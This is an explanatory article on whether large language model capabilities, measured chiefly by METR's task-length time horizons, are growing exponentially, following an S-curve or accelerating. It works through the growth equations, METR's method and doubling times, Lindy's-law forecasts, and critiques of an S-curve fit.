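# Whether progress in large language models follows an S-curve or continues exponentially

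## Exponential growth, S-curves and how AI capability is measured

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then write text or code and carry out whole tasks on instruction. Their measured abilities have risen steeply since 2019. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of software task they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and o3, from April 2025, at about 110 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

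Forecasters disagree about how the series will continue. It may keep growing by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth. It may follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens as it nears a ceiling. Or the growth rate itself may keep rising.

Kwa and colleagues calculate that if the exponential trend holds, models will manage tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but if the curve has a ceiling of 100 hours, they will never manage tasks that long. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that such forecasts already shape policy and people's choices of degree and career. The Indian Express, in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, describes Wall Street investors searching METR's chart for signs that the boom is tapering off or accelerating, while AI companies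 spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips.

### The growth equations

Write *x* for the quantity, *t* for time and *r* for the growth rate. Exponential growth is then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x, \qquad x(t) = x_0\,e^{rt}$$

In exponential growth, the amount added per unit of time is a fixed fraction of the amount already there, as with compound interest. The doubling time is ln 2 / *r*, or about 0.69 / *r*. It does not depend on *x*, so going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

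The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838 to describe a population that runs short of food or room. It adds one factor:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right), \qquad x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{x_0} - 1\right)e^{-rt}}$$

*K* is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. Dividing the left-hand equation by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, *r*(1 − *x*/*K*). This rate falls from the start of a logistic curve. It is 99% of *r* when *x* is 1% of *K*, 90% when *x* is 10% of *K*, and 50% when *x* is half of *K*.

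The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, but the decline is hard to see at first because *x* is rising. A slightly smaller percentage of a much larger quantity is still a larger amount, so the amount added per month keeps increasing until *x* reaches half of the ceiling, *K*. Absolute growth is greatest at this point, called the inflection point. (On other S-shaped curves, it can fall below or above half the ceiling.) Two people can therefore look at the same logistic curve and give different dates for when growth "began to slow", depending on whether they mean the percentage rate or the absolute amount.

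### A worked example

Suppose a model can handle tasks of about 1 hour today, and that this length doubles every four months. The pace is realistic: METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. Now set beside it a logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 64 hours, a figure with no significance beyond easy arithmetic. With *t* in months,

$$x_{\text{exp}}(t) = 2^{t/4}, \qquad x_{\text{log}}(t) = \frac{64}{1 + 64\cdot 2^{-t/4}}$$

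| Month | Exponential (hours) | Logistic (hours) | Doubling time of the logistic at its growth rate that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 1 | 4.1 months |
| 12 | 8 | 7.1 | 4.5 months |
| 24 | 64 | 32 | 8 months |
| 36 | 512 | 57 | 36 months |

After a year the curves are 11% apart, which is too small a gap to detect in measurements of a single model. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The curves differ by a factor of two after two years and a factor of nine after three. By then, one gives 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and the other gives 57 hours, or about a week and a half.

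On an ordinary axis, where each hour takes up the same space, the exponential gains 7 hours in the first year, 56 in the second and 448 in the third. The apparent "knee" where growth takes off depends on where the chart ends, and moves a year to the right if the chart is extended by a year. The logistic curve gains about 6 hours in the first year and 25 in each of the next two. At month 24 it is climbing faster, in hours per month, than at any earlier time. An observer with only the data up to that point would see a steepening line, even though the doubling time has already lengthened from four months to eight.

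A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Here the exponential is a straight line, with three doublings every year. The logistic curve has 2.9 doublings in the first year, 2.2 in the second and 0.8 in the third; it bends downwards throughout, with no inflection point. Early slowing is therefore easier to see on a logarithmic chart, but only if the measurements are good enough to show a slight bend. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns about a corresponding problem with fitting S-curves. The left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when only that side is fitted.

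Growth can also be faster than exponential, which means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling in the example again takes four months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the quantity reaches about 10 hours at month 12, about 415 at month 24 and about 3.8 million at month 36. The doubling times add up to 40 months, so the formula gives infinity at month 40. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, such a formula can hold only for a limited time. In milder versions, the doubling times shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, and the formula never reaches infinity at a finite date.

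Superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, curves upwards on a logarithmic axis. If the doubling time instead drops once, from seven months to four, the plot shows two straight segments, the second steeper, because growth is exponential both before and after the change.

### Performance, adoption, cost and inputs

The Indian Express recalls rising charts from two earlier technology booms. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, observed that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year, which became known as Moore's law. During the internet boom, the stock analyst Mary Meeker moved markets with slides on the growth of e-commerce, online advertising and mobile phones. Moore charted a technical property of a product, while Meeker charted adoption and spending. Both rose steeply, but growth in one kind of measure gives little information about growth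 in the other.

A performance curve plots how well a technology does its job. An adoption curve plots how many people or places use it, and it has a known ceiling, since no more than 100% of households can own a telephone. Adoption therefore levels off eventually even if the product keeps improving, so a flattening adoption curve is not evidence that performance has stalled. Adoption can also lag behind performance. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people need time to fit AI systems into their work.

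Cost curves plot the price of a fixed piece of work over time. They slope downwards, so they have a halving time instead of the doubling time used for the other curves. The price of matching last year's best result can fall for years even if no model improves on that result.

Inputs are the computing power, data, money and electricity that developers put in. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of 5 to 6 months for the computing power used to train the leading models between 2010 and 2024. It presents that growth alongside a curve of task lengths that doubles about every 7 months, and concludes that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. At that rate, task length would grow more than 1,000-fold in six years, but whether a task 1,000 times as long requires 1,000 times the capability depends on how difficulty rises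 with length.

Performance and inputs can also grow at different rates. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025. Bengio and colleagues say that this and similar gains came largely without larger training runs, and they credit reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed the rise. It is just as easy to overestimate progress by tracking only spending, which can keep doubling while each doubling improves performance less.

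### Three measures of AI capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and benchmark accuracy is the share that a model gets right. Accuracy has a built-in ceiling of 100%. Once models approach it, researchers write a harder test whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts, observes that this leaves no common scale for drawing a long-term trend line.

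METR devised the time horizon to get round this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR estimates it from the model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person 4 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than the model's working time, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. The scale has no upper limit, but the available test tasks limit what can be measured. METR has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at that time.

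Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, and Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several of them. The points have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

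### Four views of the curve

Those who expect exponential growth to continue take the recent trend as the best guide to the next few years. METR calls a logistic curve a poor fit to its time horizons because it has seen no evidence of their growth slowing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, from November 2026. METR used a task set with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In that account, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

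Ge and colleagues argue that growth may already be slowing. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for models released up to November 2025 and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper. They call this a plausible reading of the data rather than a forecast, and say continued exponential growth is also plausible.

The same paper also models a different view, in which progress is a succession of S-curves. Training larger models on more data raised performance until, on this account, it became prohibitively expensive. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, then produced a new rise. Each technique eventually levels off, but if the next one takes over early enough, the combined curve can look exponential for a long time. A forecast then depends on whether the next technique arrives before the current one runs out, and a smooth trend line does not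 show in advance that it won't.

The remaining view is that growth is faster than exponential, because AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on a METR investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. A single increase in the growth rate would also fit the kinked line, in which a faster exponential follows a slower one. Growth would be faster than exponential only if the rate kept increasing.

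## The case for continued exponential growth

The case rests mainly on METR's time horizons, which have grown by a roughly constant percentage for years at a stretch. The essayist Scott Alexander makes a separate argument based only on the trend's age. He thinks a trend whose causes nobody understands should by default continue for about as long as it already has.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

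METR begins by timing how long people take to complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, lasting from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning. The team wrote the other 66, which take a person one to 30 seconds, because GPT-3 failed every task in the first two sets. In one of these short tasks, the model has to pick out the shell script from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". In a nine-minute task, it has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a program for testing stock trades, with a target of 30 times the original speed.

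The people who attempted the tasks were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. The RE-Bench problems all count as eight hours, and a model succeeds on one if it matches the average score people reached in about that time. Leaving out failed human attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, since people often failed them more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues think this bias understates what models can do.

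Each model then attempts each task about eight times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. Another program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail.

The next step is to find the task length at which the model passes half the time. METR fits this equation to each model's passes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

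Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in the models they tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

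The equation describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths at a single date. Its logistic form would be the same whether progress over the years was exponential, S-shaped or anything else.

METR brings in time only in the last step, when it plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

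### The seven-month doubling

From GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025, the horizon of frontier models doubled every 207 days, by an estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Release date accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential with other curves. A straight line through the raw hours fit badly, and so did a hyperbolic curve. They chose not to fit curves with more parameters, because a dozen models are too few to determine the extra parameters. One such curve is the double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows. It includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. They also rejected the logistic because, without any sign of levelling off, they thought it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They therefore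 preferred the exponential partly because it is the simplest curve that fits. The data up to 2025 count against linear growth but are compatible with a ceiling far above the horizons models had reached by then.

Two checks suggest that the trend is not an artifact of the method. The 80% horizon doubles every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues also first measured only models from 2023 onwards, on tasks of a minute or more, and later wrote very short tasks to test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The line through the newer models, extended back to 2019, agreed with the trend across the whole period. This is better evidence than a close fit to data they already had, although they wrote the short tasks knowing what they wanted to measure.

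Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work harder than a test, such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Models did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length would predict. But in both the messier and the tidier half of tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Even the messier tasks were fairly tidy, since none scored above 8 out of 16, while Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15.

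On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every 70 days. Inaccurate estimates of task length probably explain part of that speed. Annotators had labeled four of the bugs as taking under 15 minutes to fix, but METR's contractors took between 8 and 84 minutes. If the easy tasks take longer than their labels suggest, the older models were more capable than they appear, and growth was slower than measured.

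METR is more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon. A task that is unusually easy for AI raises the horizon of every model that can do it, so errors tend to shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Some of these shifts may be large. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix bugs in METR's own software as the people who maintained the code, so a model's horizon depends heavily on whose time is used to measure the tasks. When METR applied its method to the human test-takers, their horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid them for up to eight hours a task. Kwa and colleagues think that figure is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early.

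An error in a model's estimated time horizon changes a forecast little if the growth rate is right. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes, using a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, a horizon of one working month is about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by another 4.8 years. The case for continued exponential growth therefore depends mainly on how stable the doubling time has been.

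### The doubling time since 2023

The doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete has fallen. In January 2026, METR released a new version of its estimates that used 228 tasks instead of 170 and calculated the trend from three starting years.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
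| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row barely changed because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the other rows, the new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 (35% and 57%) and raising those of GPT-5 (55%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (11%). METR thinks the new tasks are probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty, but it considers them an improvement overall.

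The growth rate of horizons since 2024 is about 1.8 times the rate since 2019 with the old tasks and 2.2 times with the new ones. If the rate had been constant, the two would differ only through noise, which may explain some of the gap. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend, which was based on seven models, though they found that o3 lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006). A forecast of continued exponential growth now needs to specify a rate, because the annual growth factors in the table differ almost fivefold.

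In March 2026, METR made a further correction, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so with a four-month doubling time it delays any forecast by less than six weeks.

Growth in 2026 was faster than some close observers expected. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast in case the faster recent pace was real, as she explained in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, more than twice that of its predecessor, released two and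 a half months earlier. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

In May, METR added an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart, but could give only a lower bound of 16 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next full update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites two of its findings, as reported by the news site The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

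Comparing the new result with METR's January figures gives a rough test of the exponential forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra followed a little over nine months later. Over that time, the long-run doubling time of 196 days would have taken the horizon to about 14 hours, one of 131 days to 24 hours, and one of 89 days to 49 hours. A working week is 40 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was itself uncertain, but the long-run rate was clearly too slow, and these numbers show no sign of growth tailing off.

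Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for month-long tasks was mid-2029, but the forecast has since moved earlier. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a month-long one of 167 hours takes about two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach the month-long horizon around April 2027. Even at the old doubling time of 196 days, it would do so in the autumn of 2027.

### Where METR doubts its own numbers

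The horizon estimates for the newest models matter most for telling whether growth is slowing, but they are also the least reliable. The January set had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and had estimated how long the other 26 would take. When a model passes nearly all the tasks, its results give little information about how much longer a task it could complete. Cotra described the tests behind the chart as nearly saturated, which is why the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide.

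METR also warns that it does not test every model. A gap in the chart is therefore not evidence of a pause in progress.

Kwa and colleagues believe that most of the uncertainty in their forecasts comes from possible changes in the trend and possible differences between test tasks and real work. They expect limits on computing power to slow the growth of horizons somewhat. They expect training in agency, the ability to take many steps towards completing a task, to speed it up. However, they note that the gains since 2024 might be a one-time boost from easy improvements, in which case growth would slow once developers had used them up.

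That training may have made models less likely to repeat actions that had already failed. Such repetition accounted for 12 of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. A model that can recover from mistakes can complete longer tasks, but once a particular mistake is rare, reducing it further brings little gain, so continued growth needs new sources of improvement.

### Does the trend hold outside the tests?

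Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

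METR's November update included some of these harder cases. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not judge any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did improve at test design, reaching a level METR called "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But grades of this kind have no doubling time, so they cannot show whether judgment is improving exponentially. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

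OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks its researchers needed done. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These four percentages allow a rough calculation with METR's equation, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges. The 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. So horizons at OpenAI also seem to have grown fast, at a pace close to METR's but from a much lower level. The 80% horizon, however, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the success rate falls more gently with task length in October than in March. The 80% figures are less reliable, since they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the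 data.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects mainly that METR's time horizons are much longer than those in company data. He estimated what METR's 80% horizons would be for recent models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than the charts implied.

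Some of the gap may have the same cause as the gap METR found with its own software. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume researchers who already know the code, its tasks would count as several times longer by METR's usual standard. A factor of 5 to 18 would explain much, but not all, of a 33-fold gap. A constant gap would only delay the forecast exponential growth by about a year and a half, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more damaging to the forecast because it means that the growth rates differ. But he bases it on a few months of data from OpenAI and on horizons for METR's tasks that he inferred from another index.

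### How long should a trend of unknown cause last?

METR's data show roughly exponential growth, at one rate or another, up to late 2026, but they don't show how long it will continue. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) offers a default answer for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress. He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but objects to assuming that this one will end about now. His criticism covers the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons, among other forecasts.

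Alexander says the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict when an epidemic will peak. For AI, he thinks people understand some causes, such as the cost of data centres, but not others, such as why larger models keep getting better. Without any such understanding, he would use Lindy's law, by which he means that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has.

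His illustration is a geyser with a sign giving the time since it last erupted. If the sign reads 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to arrive right at the end of a very long cycle. If it reads ten minutes, an eruption in the next hour is likely.

The formula behind this takes a few lines. Let *T* be the time the trend has lasted so far and *L* its total length when it ends, which nobody knows. Suppose that the observer turns up at a random moment in its life. Then *T*/*L*, the fraction already over, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within *t* more years if *L* is less than *T* + *t*, or in other words if *T*/*L* is greater than *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of that is

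$$P(\text{ends within } t) = 1 - \frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The geyser that erupted ten minutes ago has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting within the next hour. For the other one, the chance is about one in a billion. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 gives the same formula. In that distribution, the chance of lasting beyond a given length is inversely proportional to that length, so a trend that has lasted seven years has a 50% chance of reaching 14 and a 25% chance of reaching 28.

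Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes *T* seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%. He admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. In Alexander's rule, *T* is the time since the trend last changed shape. Judging by METR's doubling times, this seems to have happened around 2024, and the first reasoning models came out in September of that year. If the current trend began with them, *T* is only about two years.

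| Trend ends within | If it began in 2019 (*T* = 7) | If it began in 2024 (*T* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 33% |
| 2 years | 22% | 50% |
| 7 years | 50% | 78% |
| 14 years | 67% | 88% |

Dating the trend from 2024 instead of 2019 raises the chance of a change within two years from 22% to 50%. Neither date is obviously right. The case for 2019 is that horizons have grown exponentially ever since, even if the rate has increased. The case for 2024 is that forecasts of month-long tasks in 2027 rely on the faster rate, which is only about two years old. A forecaster who combines the recent doubling time with the 2019 start date gets both the faster growth and the trend's longer expected life, and needs a reason for combining them.

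In this calculation, any change in the trend's shape counts as its end, whether that is a plateau, a return to the slower growth of 2019–2023 or a further acceleration. The chance that AI progress levels off is therefore lower than the 22% chance that the trend ends.

There is a difficulty with the words "on average" too. In the formula above, the median remaining life is *T*: there is an even chance that the trend lasts more than seven further years. The mean is infinite. To get it, one adds up the chances of surviving to each future date,

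$$\int_0^\infty \frac{T}{T+t}\,dt$$

and these shrink so slowly that the sum grows without limit. A version of Lindy's law in which the mean remaining life equals *T* needs a Pareto exponent of 2. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining life drops to 2.9 years. Nothing in the argument from ignorance says which exponent is right for AI, so the 22% is less firm than it looks even for someone who accepts 2019 as the starting date.

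The long tail also produces odd results. With *T* at seven years, the formula gives a one-in-three chance that the trend lasts more than another 14 years. Starting from a 40-hour horizon and doubling every four months, models would by then be handling tasks that take a person longer than the age of the universe. This isn't strictly impossible, because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, a system able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, with no task too long for it. But the scale would have stopped measuring anything well before then.

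Alexander puts the burden of proof on those who expect a plateau. If they claim to understand the causes of AI progress, he wants to see their model, including how fast they think data centres and algorithms will improve. If they make no such claim, he asks why they haven't used Lindy's law. The second challenge is weaker than it sounds, because Lindy's law with a starting date of 2024 gives even odds of a change within two years.

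The first demand applies equally to those who expect growth to continue, because everyone knows at least something about the process. Under Lindy's law, a trend becomes safer as it ages. A seven-year-old trend has about a 14% chance of ending each year, and a 14-year-old trend about 7%. This makes much less sense for a process that uses up something finite than for one about which nothing is known except that it has survived. If each doubling of the horizon needs a large increase in computing power, money or electricity, the risk of a slowdown rises each time. On the other hand, data centres already under construction make a stop in the next year or two less likely than the formula implies. Alexander himself says that forecasters who study the inputs think the current rate of scaling can continue for another few years. For that period at least, their estimates are a better guide than the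 age of the trend.

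## The case that growth is already slowing

Claims that language models are levelling off are older than METR's chart. In April 2024, thirteen months after the release of GPT-4, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. In it, he disputed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, that the models' capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study Mollick cited had instead measured how fast the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling.

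Marcus then plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They rose sharply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, the newest version at the time. Because a score near 100% has little room to rise, he also looked at a test that models were still bad at, the *New York Times* puzzle Connections, on which he thought bright people could score 90% or more. He again found a large improvement with GPT-4 and a modest one afterwards. He also noted that five to seven recent models had caught up with GPT-4 and that none was clearly ahead. He called the MMLU plot "tentative evidence" of diminishing returns, and suggested that a wall he had warned of in 2022 might finally be near.

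METR's later measurements suggest that Marcus was right about those thirteen months. On the tasks METR adopted in January 2026, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version has one of 3.6 minutes. GPT-4o, released a month after Marcus wrote, has a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes. The lull is milder on METR's older tasks, where the three models have horizons of 5.4, 8.5 and 9.2 minutes. But it did not last: OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, five months after his article, and by April 2025 o3 had reached 121 minutes, more than twenty times the horizon of GPT-4o.

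*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a similar reply to Mollick from 2026, argues that four benchmarks he had presented as exponential look more like S-curves. All four are scored out of 100%, so their curves have to flatten however good the models become. Ge and colleagues made a more serious case because they found an S-curve in METR's time horizons, which have no maximum score.

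### One S-curve through fifteen models

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted a single logistic curve to the models' 50% horizons. In the notation used earlier, with *d* for a model's release date, the curve is

$$h(d) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(d - d_0)}}$$

*K* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *d*₀ the date of the inflection point. Fitting the curve means finding the three values that minimize the squared errors in *h*. The fit puts *d*₀ at 6 June 2025, more than five months before the newest model in the data. According to Ge and colleagues, METR had ruled out an early plateau because its own S-curve put the inflection point far in the future, so the new date removed that reason for preferring the exponential.

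The inflection date also gives a rough ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve that fits both passes through about 100 minutes in early June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at 173 minutes, would already have been most of the way to that ceiling.

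Much of the apparent slowdown comes from one model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The time horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, a doubling time of about four months. Fifteen weeks later, it had risen to only 173 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a doubling time of more than ten months. But METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, also from November 2025, at 289 minutes on the same tasks, which gives a doubling time since GPT-5 of a little over three months.

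METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the model is not among the paper's 15. The result's confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it alone could not refute a 200-minute ceiling. The interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max was also wide, at 81 to 411 minutes. Because the results for two models from the same month differ so much, the data are too noisy to date a slowdown to a particular week in June.

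### Why the smaller error is weak evidence

Ge and colleagues compared their curves with METR's exponential by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and METR's estimate for each language model. The units must be squared minutes, since every horizon in the data is under three hours. The square root in the last column roughly shows the typical error. The three two-part curves come from their second model, which multiplies base ability by reasoning ability.

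| Curve | What the fit tries to match | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, S-curves | Passes and failures on tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | Passes and failures on tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | Passes and failures on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

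The single S-curve has by far the smallest error, but it is the only curve in the table fitted to minimise that error. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues say this makes the comparison unfair.

Measuring squared error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, so the comparison depends mostly on the last four or five. A 10% error on GPT-5.1 Codex Max is about 17 minutes, which adds about 300 to the total before averaging. A 10% error on the original GPT-4, whose time horizon is 5.4 minutes, adds 0.3. A curve could be wrong about GPT-2 by a factor of ten and its total would barely rise, because GPT-2's horizon is two seconds.

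A rough refit of the exponential to METR's old estimates gives about 130 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, against a measured 173, and about 90 for GPT-5, against 138. It is also too low for o3 and Grok 4, and these four misses account for most of its error. So the exponential did badly in this comparison mainly because recent models did better than it predicted, which is a poor reason to expect a plateau. The S-curve did better because it could climb steeply through 2025 and then bend just before the data ended.

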